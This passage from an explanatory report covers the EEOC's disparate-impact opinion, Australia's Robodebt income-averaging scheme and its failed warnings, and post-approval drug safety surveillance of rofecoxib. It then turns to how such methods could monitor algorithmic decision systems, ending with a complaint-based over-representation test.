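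Former leaders of the agencies concerned have disputed the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell, they point out that the Supreme Court has applied both parts of Title VII for years without finding a conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and it can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Mobley's age claim rests on a separate law. The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July 2026, and the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November rescinding their interpretive parts, to take effect in January 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The EEOC would then no longer tell employers to calculate an impact ratio, though they still could.

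The EEOC has also proposed to stop collecting the annual workforce reports, which Seyfarth describes as the government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on US workforces.

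## Automated welfare debts in Australia

Academic researchers exposed the faults in the cost score and the hiring software because neither the vendors nor their customers had made the right comparison. In Australia, the Department of Human Services made such a comparison in 2014, checking welfare debts calculated by a proposed automatic method against manual calculations. Just over 95% of the debts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The department used the method anyway, from 2015 until November 2019.

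The scheme, commonly called Robodebt, aimed to recover money from people who had under-reported their wages while receiving benefits. Human Services ran it, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the method was inaccurate and unlawful.

Robodebt applied a fixed rule written by officials. It used no machine learning, and its errors did not come from drift, because the rule was wrong from the start. It still caused slow aggregate harm, because it repeated one mistake across hundreds of thousands of decisions, each of which looked like an ordinary notice of overpayment. A clerk who checked a notice against the rule would have found the arithmetic correct. As with the cost score, the designers 

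used a figure that was easy to obtain, a person's yearly pay, instead of the one that mattered.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, but employers report pay to the tax office for a whole year or for a period of employment within it. Income averaging divides the reported amount equally among the fortnights in that period.

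Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. The real rules are more complicated, and all amounts in this section are in Australian dollars. A café worker earns $1,400 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and receives the benefit from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the employer reports $18,200 for the year. If the employer gives the whole year as the period of employment, the average is $18,200 / 26, or $700 a fortnight.

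| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | $1,400 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged wages | $700 | $700 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged wages | No claim | $200 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $300 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $3,900, and a 10% penalty raises it to $4,290. The worker reported every dollar correctly and owes nothing. The average understates the worker's income from July to December, but this doesn't reduce the supposed debt because the worker claimed no benefit in those months.

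Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that it fails for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If someone on the benefit all year earned $200 every second fortnight and reported none of it, the average would be $100 a fortnight and the system would find no debt. Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged incomes, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable.

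### From data match to debt collector

Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years, but it used mismatches only to choose files for review. Each year staff examined the 20,000 or so files with the strongest signs of overpayment, and asked employers for exact pay details if the recipient couldn't explain the difference. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the process that replaced these reviews. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year.

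The department told people to explain the mismatch online, and left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to steer them to the website. It wrote to the addresses it had on file, although some people had stopped receiving benefits years before. Replying could do as much damage as ignoring the letter. The café worker would have seen the right employer and the right yearly pay, and would probably have confirmed them. The website didn't warn people that the system would then spread that pay over the whole year.

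The new process moved the burden of proof to the recipient. Staff had previously needed evidence to establish a debt, but now the debt stood unless the recipient could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people they needed to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business.

The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. If people still received benefits, the department deducted repayments from them. It sent private debt collectors after former recipients who didn't respond, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector. It could also order the tax office or a bank to hand over a person's money. The system generated the vast majority of these orders automatically, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*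 (2026) reported that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. The error compounds as an averaged income becomes a debt, the debt attracts a penalty, and the total becomes an order to a bank, without anyone checking what the person earned in even one fortnight.

The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

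### The number of people and the amount of money

A Senate committee estimated in its final report, *Accountability and justice* (May 2022), that the government had raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government had pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million.

The Royal Commission reported refunds of $746 million to some 381,000 people, within 1% of the Senate's amount, and write-offs totalling $1.751 billion. The write-offs probably include the refunded debts, because the two amounts add up to about $2.5 billion, far more than the Senate's estimate of all debts raised. The remaining 52,000 or so people had presumably paid nothing before the government cancelled their debts. In July 2023 Prime Minister Albanese referred to more than 500,000 victims in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt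 Scheme* but gave no breakdown. That number may include people who had to answer a letter but never received an averaged debt.

### Why successful appeals don't measure the error rate

About 80% of the letters that Human Services sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the rest a "20 per cent error rate", which the department denied. The larger problem was that the system could record a debt when someone simply failed to reply. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaging. The 80% can't be treated as a positive predictive value, because the debts it counts were the system's own output.

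Appeals offer a more independent check. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had set aside 960 welfare debts out of 2,699 appeals and varied another 132, as Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* reported. About 40% of appeals therefore succeeded at least partly. These figures cover all kinds of welfare debt, and the tribunal could also set a debt aside because of serious hardship. But even if every appeal concerned Robodebt and the tribunal never made a mistake, the success rate would still depend on who appealed:

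share of appeals that succeed = e × w / [e × w + (1 − e) × c]

Here e is the share of debts that are wrong, w is the chance that a person with a wrong debt appeals, and c is the chance that a person with a correct debt appeals. Two invented schemes show how much this matters.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Debts issued | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong debts | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against wrong debts | 80 (4%) | 80 (1%) |
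| Appeals against correct debts | 80 (1%) | 80 (4%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |

Scheme B makes four times as many errors as Scheme A but has the same success rate. Robodebt had features of both. People with old payslips and a lawyer were more likely to appeal and to win. People who had never received the letter, or couldn't work out how the department had calculated the amount, often had wrong debts and little chance of contesting them.

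A random sample avoids this bias because the investigator chooses which debts to check. A sample of 400 averaged debts would have given an error rate within about 5 percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049). Staff would have needed fortnightly pay records from employers, which they had the legal power to obtain. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, checking 400 debts would have taken about a week. Even if records for one debt in ten no longer existed, staff could easily have distinguished an error rate of 20% from one of 80%. The department came closest to such a check with its 2014 comparison. But a count of mismatches gives a $2 error the same weight as a $2,000 one, so a useful sample would also have recorded the size of each error.

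### Five years of warnings

The Royal Commission traced a long series of warnings. The main ones were these.

| Date | Warning | Who held it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Over 95% of averaged debts differ from manual calculations | Human Services | Work on the scheme continued |
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | Social Services, then Human Services | Officials removed averaging from the proposal to Cabinet |
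| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot don't respond | Human Services | Staff drafted a briefing for the department's head, but a manager stopped it |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Staff report wrong debts | Supervisors, then the department's head and the minister | The department publicly dismissed a whistle-blower's claims |
| From 2016 | Tribunal members reject averaged debts | Human Services | The department corrected single cases |
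| December 2016 to January 2017 | Recipients, charities and the press report wrong debts | The public and ministers | The minister improved the website and kept averaging |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman questions the scheme's legality | The Ombudsman | Officials misled the investigation |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants at PwC draft a critical report | Human Services | The department never took delivery of it |
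| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises that averaging is not permissible | Social Services | Officials left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | The government's solicitors find no legal basis for averaging | Human Services | The department took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General reaches the same view | Human Services | The minister learned of it five weeks later |

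Within the departments, the promised savings made these warnings unwelcome. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and the Royal Commission concluded that the package could not save that much without averaging. To make the method lawful, Parliament would have had to change the rules retrospectively for benefits already received. Instead, Cabinet approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income. In 2016 officials told the minister about completed reviews and savings, but not about the concerns of staff such as Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had reported problems to her managers.

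The tribunal could correct individual debts but could not change the rule that produced them. Justice Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted the method in about 114. These decisions are also a biased sample, but some of their reasoning applied to every averaged debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. The official in charge of internal reviews later admitted she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

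The tribunal held these first-stage hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. Human Services complied with each ruling without appealing, but kept averaging other people's incomes. Kyrou recounts that in May 2018 an official recommended against one appeal because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a court's 2021 judgment that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

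The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, relied on the departments for information. In early 2017 Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman asked again, the department supplied the advice but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported technical faults but concluded that the rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited that report when people questioned the scheme. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a passage on the scheme's legality for a second report, but removed it after the head of Human Services objected.

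Press coverage made the problem widely known but gave no one the power to stop it. Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

The courts had that power, and Human Services tried to avoid a ruling. When a recipient named Masterton sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. But her lawsuit led the government's solicitors to examine averaging and recommend asking the Solicitor-General for advice. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. On 19 November 2019, almost three years after newspapers began reporting many wrong debts, the minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging. The government settled Amato's case soon afterwards, with a court declaration that averaged income could not establish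 a debt.

### Divided responsibility or deliberate persistence

Robodebt can look like an example of the problem of many hands, since Social Services knew the law while Human Services ran the system. Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme was lawful, unaware that his department's lawyers had advised otherwise. The tax office took no specific steps to check that every use of its data was lawful. Lawyers at Social Services left the advice from the law firm Clayton Utz with the policy officials who had requested it, and those officials did nothing with it.

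Divided responsibility does not explain officials' false statements, however. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while the departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either to prosecutors because key admissions in its investigation were not admissible in a criminal trial.

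The 2026 investigation found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services until September 2017, and Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had judged both more severely, finding that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the 2026 investigation attributed Morrison's failure to recognize misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the investigation had rejected key findings against him.

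Apart from the question of corruption, an inquiry by the public service's regulator found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice (SBS, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*).

Deliberate concealment best explains why Cabinet in 2015 and the Ombudsman in 2017 missed their chances to stop the scheme. But the division of work made concealment easier, because Social Services depended on Human Services for an accurate description of the system, and the Ombudsman depended on both. The two corruption findings don't cover the neglected advice of 2018 or the delays of 2019. The Royal Commission saw no bad faith in the delay in passing on the Solicitor-General's opinion, and suggested that a culture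 of discouraging bad news was partly to blame. But the May 2018 recommendation shows that at least one official still wanted to keep the question from the public.

More evidence would probably have changed little within Human Services, because the department already had the 2014 comparison and the pilot results. The Ombudsman could have made better use of it. An independent random sample of debts, checked against employers' pay records, would have tested the scheme's accuracy without relying on the departments' account. Ministers would then have found it much harder to present the Ombudsman's April 2017 report as an endorsement, although the sample would not have settled whether averaging was lawful.

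Later reforms aim to get such evidence to someone who can act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The law that replaced the tribunal requires the new tribunal's president to report systemic problems to ministers, and requires the tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. Kyrou believes these provisions would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017. He accepts that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering to settle, much as Human Services tried to do with Masterton.

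## How drug safety systems find harm after approval

Robodebt ran for more than four years without anyone outside the departments routinely checking a sample of its debts. Medicines get closer attention, as regulators require manufacturers to keep collecting reports of suspected harm for as long as a drug is on sale. They do so because the trials before approval are small. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) notes that these trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants and often leave out people with several illnesses. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack from 0.5% to 1%, and half of 3,000 participants take it. Researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks in that half and seven or eight in the other, and more often than not the difference would not be statistically significant.

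The painkiller rofecoxib had roughly this kind of effect. The US company Merck launched it in May 1999 under the brand name Vioxx and promoted it as a safer alternative to older arthritis drugs. More than 80 million people took it. In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. In the trial, 0.5% of rofecoxib patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of naproxen patients (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*).

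VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The second explanation prevailed at first, although naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five to account for the whole gap, far more than aspirin does. A warning went onto rofecoxib's label in April 2002. In September 2004 a trial called APPROVe, which compared rofecoxib with placebo in people with a history of bowel polyps, found nearly twice as many cardiovascular events with rofecoxib. The difference appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) calls this the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history.

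Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, estimated that rofecoxib caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, give a worldwide figure of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure is probably much too high, because it applies the excess risk from the APPROVe trial, whose participants took the drug for up to three years, to all 80 million users, many of whom took it for only a few weeks.

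About three quarters of all US rofecoxib prescriptions were written after 2000, when the VIGOR results were already public. If the harm was proportional to the number of prescriptions, about three quarters of the extra heart disease also occurred after 2000.

### How soon health records could have shown the risk

Each of these heart attacks looked ordinary. Almost a million Americans a year went to hospital with a heart attack, and many rofecoxib users were old or had a disease that strains the heart. In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) thought a doctor in those years was very unlikely to have connected a heart attack with the drug.

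Several teams have since used past records to test how early a count would have revealed the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. Brownstein and colleagues ran a CUSUM chart on heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without knowing which patients took the drug. Patadia and colleagues compared heart attack rates on and off rofecoxib in databases covering 30 million people in four European countries. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied 3,218 British rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. Their case-control analysis compared these patients with similar users who had none of these events. Their case-crossover analysis compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods, which cancels out lasting differences between people, such as family history.

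| Data | Method | First signal |
|---|---|---|
| Two Boston hospitals | CUSUM chart of admissions | January 2000, then continuously from November 2000 |
| European health records | Heart attack rate on and off the drug | July to September 2000 |
| British general practice records | Case-crossover | Two years after launch |
| British general practice records | Case-control | Three years after launch |
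| Voluntary reports to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Reporting ratio | October to December 2004 |

All the early signals are weaker than they look. Rofecoxib cannot explain all of the 18.5% rise in Boston's heart attack admissions while it was on sale, even though admissions returned to normal within a month of its withdrawal. A drug that doubles the risk would have that effect only if nearly a fifth of the people at risk were taking it. US prescriptions for rofecoxib and its close relative celecoxib peaked at about 52 million in 2001. If each prescription lasted a month, about 4.4 million people out of 285 million were taking one of the two drugs at any time.

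The European records initially showed 4.5 times the usual heart attack rate among users, and the ratio later settled at around two. The method did not correct for how ill the users were, and doctors may have given the new drug to their frailest patients first. Rising use could bias the British case-crossover result. When more people take a drug each month, patients are more likely to be on it just before a heart attack than a year earlier, even if the drug is harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this, but they cite a Danish study that corrects for rising use and found the association after a year and a half.

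The researchers all knew in advance which drug and which illness to look for. An agency that instead tested 1,000 drugs against 1,000 illnesses at the 5% level would get about 50,000 false signals. But in 2000 the regulators already had a specific suspicion from VIGOR, and the records could have helped them judge it. Patadia and colleagues compared taking rofecoxib with not taking it, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain their result.

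### Ratios from voluntary reports

Voluntary reports are the older source of evidence. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send suspected reactions to a national agency, and more than 100 countries pass their reports on to the WHO's database. Each report records an injury someone had while taking a drug, but nobody reports the people who took it without harm, so analysts can't calculate the rate of injury from the database. Instead, they check whether an injury makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

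Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Heart attack | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 600 | 98,400 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the injury's share of reports for the drug divided by its share for all other drugs:

proportional reporting ratio = (30 / 1,000) / (600 / 99,000) = 4.95

Heart attacks are about five times as common among reports for this drug as among reports for the others, but this does not mean that users have five times the risk. If patients sent in another 1,000 reports of stomach upset about the drug, the ratio would fall to about 2.5 with no change in the number of heart attacks. *OpenVigil FDA* (Böhm, von Hehn and colleagues, 2016) describes a free web tool that makes such comparisons using the FDA's reports.

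The ratio is unreliable when counts are small. If other drugs' reports suggest that an analyst should expect 0.01 reports of a rare injury, a single report gives a ratio of 100. Shrinkage pulls such ratios toward 1, which means no association, and pulls hardest where there is least evidence. A simple version adds half a report to both counts:

shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

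| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | Lower end of 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 6.06 | 4.95 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

After this adjustment, the single report is almost no evidence of harm, but the 30 heart attacks are still strong evidence. The method that Patadia and colleagues applied to the WHO reports works the same way but uses the whole database to estimate how large the adjustment should be. It counts a drug and injury pair as a signal if the lower end of the range is at least 2.

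### Who reports, and when

Most reactions never reach the database. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022) cites a study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 cases in six years, but its national programme received reports of only about 4% of them. Reporting was higher at one Australian hospital, where staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions.

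Underreporting would not affect the reporting ratio if doctors left the same share of every reaction to every drug unreported, but publicity makes this unlikely. Of the 2,422 heart attacks that Patadia and colleagues found in the WHO's rofecoxib reports, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the warnings. The lower end of the reporting ratio's range reached 48 in 2006, when nobody was taking the drug. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* (2017) found that physicians filed most of the early US reports on rofecoxib. After the VIGOR results appeared, physicians' reports stayed level while lawyers' reports grew substantially.

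The four-year lead of health records over voluntary reports is probably an overestimate. US doctors had been reporting heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib since its launch, but Patadia and colleagues found no such report in the WHO database before the end of 2003. Their search terms may explain the difference. They looked for "acute myocardial infarction", silent heart attacks and signs on a heart trace, but their list doesn't include plain "myocardial infarction", the term in the US analysis.

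### Testing the records every week

In active surveillance, researchers search the records of everyone who received a medicine and count the injuries, rather than waiting for reports. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, pioneered weekly searches of this kind. The FDA created its own network, Sentinel, in 2008, four years after the rofecoxib withdrawal. By 2016, Sentinel covered 178 million health plan members.

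The analysts first fix a risk window, such as the 30 days after a patient collects the drug. From the number of users, their age and sex, and the usual rate of the injury, they calculate how many injuries to expect in that window if the drug is harmless. They then compare this expected count, μ, with the observed count, c. The most common test is the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out as follows:

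LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ)

LLR is a log-likelihood ratio, as in the CUSUM chart for the veterans' score, and analysts set it to zero when c is below μ. For that chart, someone had to choose in advance how large a deterioration to detect. The MaxSPRT instead uses the increase that best fits the data, which is c / μ.

Analysts who look at the data every week need a stricter threshold than those who look once, because each look adds another chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced looks at accumulating data raise the risk of a false alarm to about 19%, and fifty raise it to about 32%. Kulldorff and Silva calculate thresholds that keep the risk at 5% however often the analysts look. The LLR must reach 3.63 if surveillance will end once the expected count reaches 20, or 3.95 if it will continue to 100.

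Suppose 10 injuries are expected so far. An analyst making a single test would announce a signal at 16 injuries. Under continuous surveillance that runs until the expected count reaches 20, 16 injuries are too few, because their log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is only 1.52. The analyst has to wait for 20 injuries, which give an LLR of 3.86.

The size of the increase matters far more than the choice of threshold. These figures from Kulldorff and Silva are for surveillance that continues to an expected count of 100:

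| True risk compared with normal | Chance of a signal | Average expected count at the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 98% | 29.9 |
| 2 times | almost 100% | 9.3 |
| 3 times | almost 100% | 2.9 |

The British case-control study estimated an 18% increase in risk for current users of rofecoxib. By the same formula, detecting an increase that small would take an expected count of roughly 250. Ending surveillance early, at an expected count of 20, also lowers the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold risk to 45%.

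The housing office's wrongful refusals also rose 1.5-fold. Its reviewer expects to find one wrongful refusal a month, so a signal would take about 30 months on average, which is no faster than using the fixed sample of 1,398 files.

The test can give a signal after a single injury if that injury happens early enough, so Kulldorff and Silva recommend waiting for at least three to six. When the risk has doubled and surveillance runs to an expected count of 20, requiring three injuries raises the chance of detection from 92% to 94% and makes the average signal come sooner, because the threshold can be lower.

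*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, a 2007 study, tested the method on past data from nine US health plans. It found signals for four of five known drug harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and none for two drug-injury pairs with no known link. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a review of such methods, the plans had about eight million members and rofecoxib was one of the five drugs.

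A strict threshold protects against chance but not against faults in the records. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's staff tried sequential tests, an old whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what trials had shown. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (2013) explains that recorded seizures had been rising, probably because clinics had improved their data collection. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023) therefore combines the MaxSPRT with a separate correction for systematic error. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) points out another weak assumption, that the data used in last month's test won't change. Hospitals and insurers often add or correct records later.

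### From a signal to a decision

After a signal appears, specialists check the data for duplicates and read the individual cases. They ask whether the injury followed the drug at a plausible interval and whether another medicine or illness explains it better. They also ask whether the injury cleared up when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and whether it returned when the patient took it again (rechallenge). They then classify the drug's role in each case as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, or record that they can't judge it.

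A rash may pass all these checks, but a heart attack can't, because stopping the drug doesn't undo it and no doctor would give the drug again to see if it caused another. Any one heart attack on rofecoxib could therefore hardly rank higher than "possible", however many there were. For such injuries, the causal evidence has to come from comparing groups, either in a trial or in a study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users. If the evidence holds up, the regulator can change the label, restrict the drug's use or have it taken off the market.

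Safety signals don't always get a fuller investigation. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025) reviewed 18 studies that had monitored vaccines through frequent repeated analysis. Two thirds aimed only to detect signals and reported no fuller investigation. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026), the researchers planned in advance to repeat the analysis under different assumptions whenever a signal crossed the threshold. The Sentinel Initiative's *PDUFA VII Sentinel System Report* lists the network's studies from 2022 to 2024, with the safety concern behind each study and the study's effect on regulation, so an outsider can check whether a signal led to anything.

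With rofecoxib, most of the delay came after detection. The label changed 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results, and the drug was withdrawn 29 months after that. Merck had further evidence in its own trials. According to HCPLive, the company's chief executive told a US Senate committee in November 2004 that its combined trials had shown no extra risk until the last one. A later analysis covered by HCPLive pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials and found that the risk was about a third higher with rofecoxib in data available by June 2001, though the result was only borderline statistically significant. A surveillance network independent of the manufacturer would have made it harder to leave the question open.

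### Rare injuries and common ones

Voluntary reports work best for rare, distinctive injuries. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and it causes 50 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis and 3,000 heart attacks. Doctors report 4% of the skin reactions, the rate in Canada, but only one in 1,000 of the heart attacks, because they seldom suspect the drug.

| | Skin reaction | Heart attack |
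|---|---|---|
| Cases if the drug were harmless | 1 | 10,000 |
| Actual cases | 51 | 13,000 |
| Reports if the drug were harmless | 0.04 | 10 |
| Actual reports | 2 | 13 |

Two reports of the skin reaction are 50 times the expected number, so a reviewer will immediately suspect a medicine. Thirteen heart attack reports instead of the expected ten could easily be chance, so they give almost no sign of a problem, even though the drug has done 60 times as much harm through heart attacks as through the skin reaction.

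Most harms from decision systems resemble the heart attacks, in that the person affected has an everyday explanation and no reason to report the system. Housing offices refuse thousands of people every year for good reasons, and a wrongful refusal arrives in the same kind of letter. Doctors also miss illnesses without software, so patients can't easily tell when software contributed to a missed diagnosis. Robodebt was a partial exception because people knew what they had earned, and many could tell that their debt was wrong. To find a modest rise in wrongful refusals, an agency will have to count outcomes in the records, as active surveillance does, and rely on complaints only for harms that people can recognize.

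### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in health care, by analogy with pharmacovigilance. Balendran and colleagues proposed a way to do this. Developers would re-evaluate a system at intervals after approval, using data from other hospitals and later years. Patients and staff could report an "adverse AI-system reaction", and hospitals would describe such events in a common vocabulary. Investigators would look for the cause, and each system would come with a list of its known harms and their frequency. They didn't test whether this approach would find harm sooner. Vanderbilt University Medical Center has since built a monitoring system based on algorithmovigilance, and Dai and colleagues' proposal to collect individual reports extends the reporting part beyond medicine.

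The equivalent of dechallenge and rechallenge is easier for software than for drugs, and it poses no danger to the patient. An investigator can rerun a stored case with one component removed, or with the previous version of the system, and see whether the result changes. This shows whether the software changed the score, but not what would have happened to the patient with a different score.

Measuring exposure and finding a comparison group are harder to transfer. The MaxSPRT requires an expected count, which analysts can calculate for a drug because pharmacies record who collected it and when. A hospital's logs may show which patients a model scored but not whether a doctor saw the score or acted on it, a gap that Vaid and colleagues wanted hospitals to close. There may also be no comparison group. Many people with arthritis never took rofecoxib, and those who did took it on and off, which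 made the case-crossover analysis possible. A housing office usually runs every application through its system from the first day. It can then only compare results before and after the system was introduced, as the researchers in Boston had to, unless it introduces the system at some branches earlier than at others.

Drug agencies share MedDRA, a dictionary of medical terms available in many languages. Public offices and employers have nothing similar for their errors. One office may file a successful appeal as "decision corrected" and another as "new evidence received", so a regulator who counted only the first category would miss the second office's cases. A dictionary helps only if analysts choose the right terms, as the search for heart attacks linked to rofecoxib showed.

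A drug's chemical composition stays the same for years, while a vendor may change its software every month. Balendran and colleagues want each report to state the version. Updates also affect the statistics. Suppose analysts have observed 50 errors and expected 50, and then an update doubles the error rate. By the time they expect another 10 errors, they will have seen 20 more. The total of 70 errors against an expected 60 gives an LLR of only 0.8, because the old version's results dilute the new version's excess errors. Restarting the count at the update would have given an LLR of 3.86 (20 errors against an expected 10), enough for a signal if the analysts planned to follow the new version up to an expected count of 20. But each restart carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm. A CUSUM chart handles such changes better because good past performance doesn't offset later errors. Analysts would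 also have to decide what counts as one product when a vendor trains a separate model for each client, as pymetrics does with its hiring software.

Finally, patients know that they have taken a medicine, and its name is on the box. Balendran and colleagues propose giving patients a leaflet, like the one that comes with a medicine, about any AI system involved in their care. People who apply for jobs or benefits often don't know that software assessed them, let alone which company made it. Active surveillance can work without their knowing, but it requires a deployer or regulator with access to the records. Anyone without that access has to rely on complaints, most of which will name the bank or office that sent the decision letter rather than the software it used.

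## Testing complaints for a pattern: mortgages and vaccines

If a group files far more complaints about a system than its share of the people affected would predict, the system may be harming that group more than others. Someone can look for this pattern without access to the organization's records. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned this idea into a statistical test and tried it on vaccine reports and mortgage refusals. Drug agencies' reporting ratios compare reports about one drug with reports about all other drugs. The new test needs reports about only one system, but the analyst must also know what kinds of people the system affected.

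### Over-representation and relative risk

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses some applicants, and an outside body collects reports from people who think this happened to them. For each group, the analyst needs two shares:

- μ⁰ is the group's share of the affected population, here everyone who applied.
- μ is the group's share of the reports.

The group's over-representation is μ / μ⁰. The analyst chooses a factor, β, and tests whether the over-representation exceeds it:

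H₀: μ ≤ β × μ⁰  
H₁: μ > β × μ⁰

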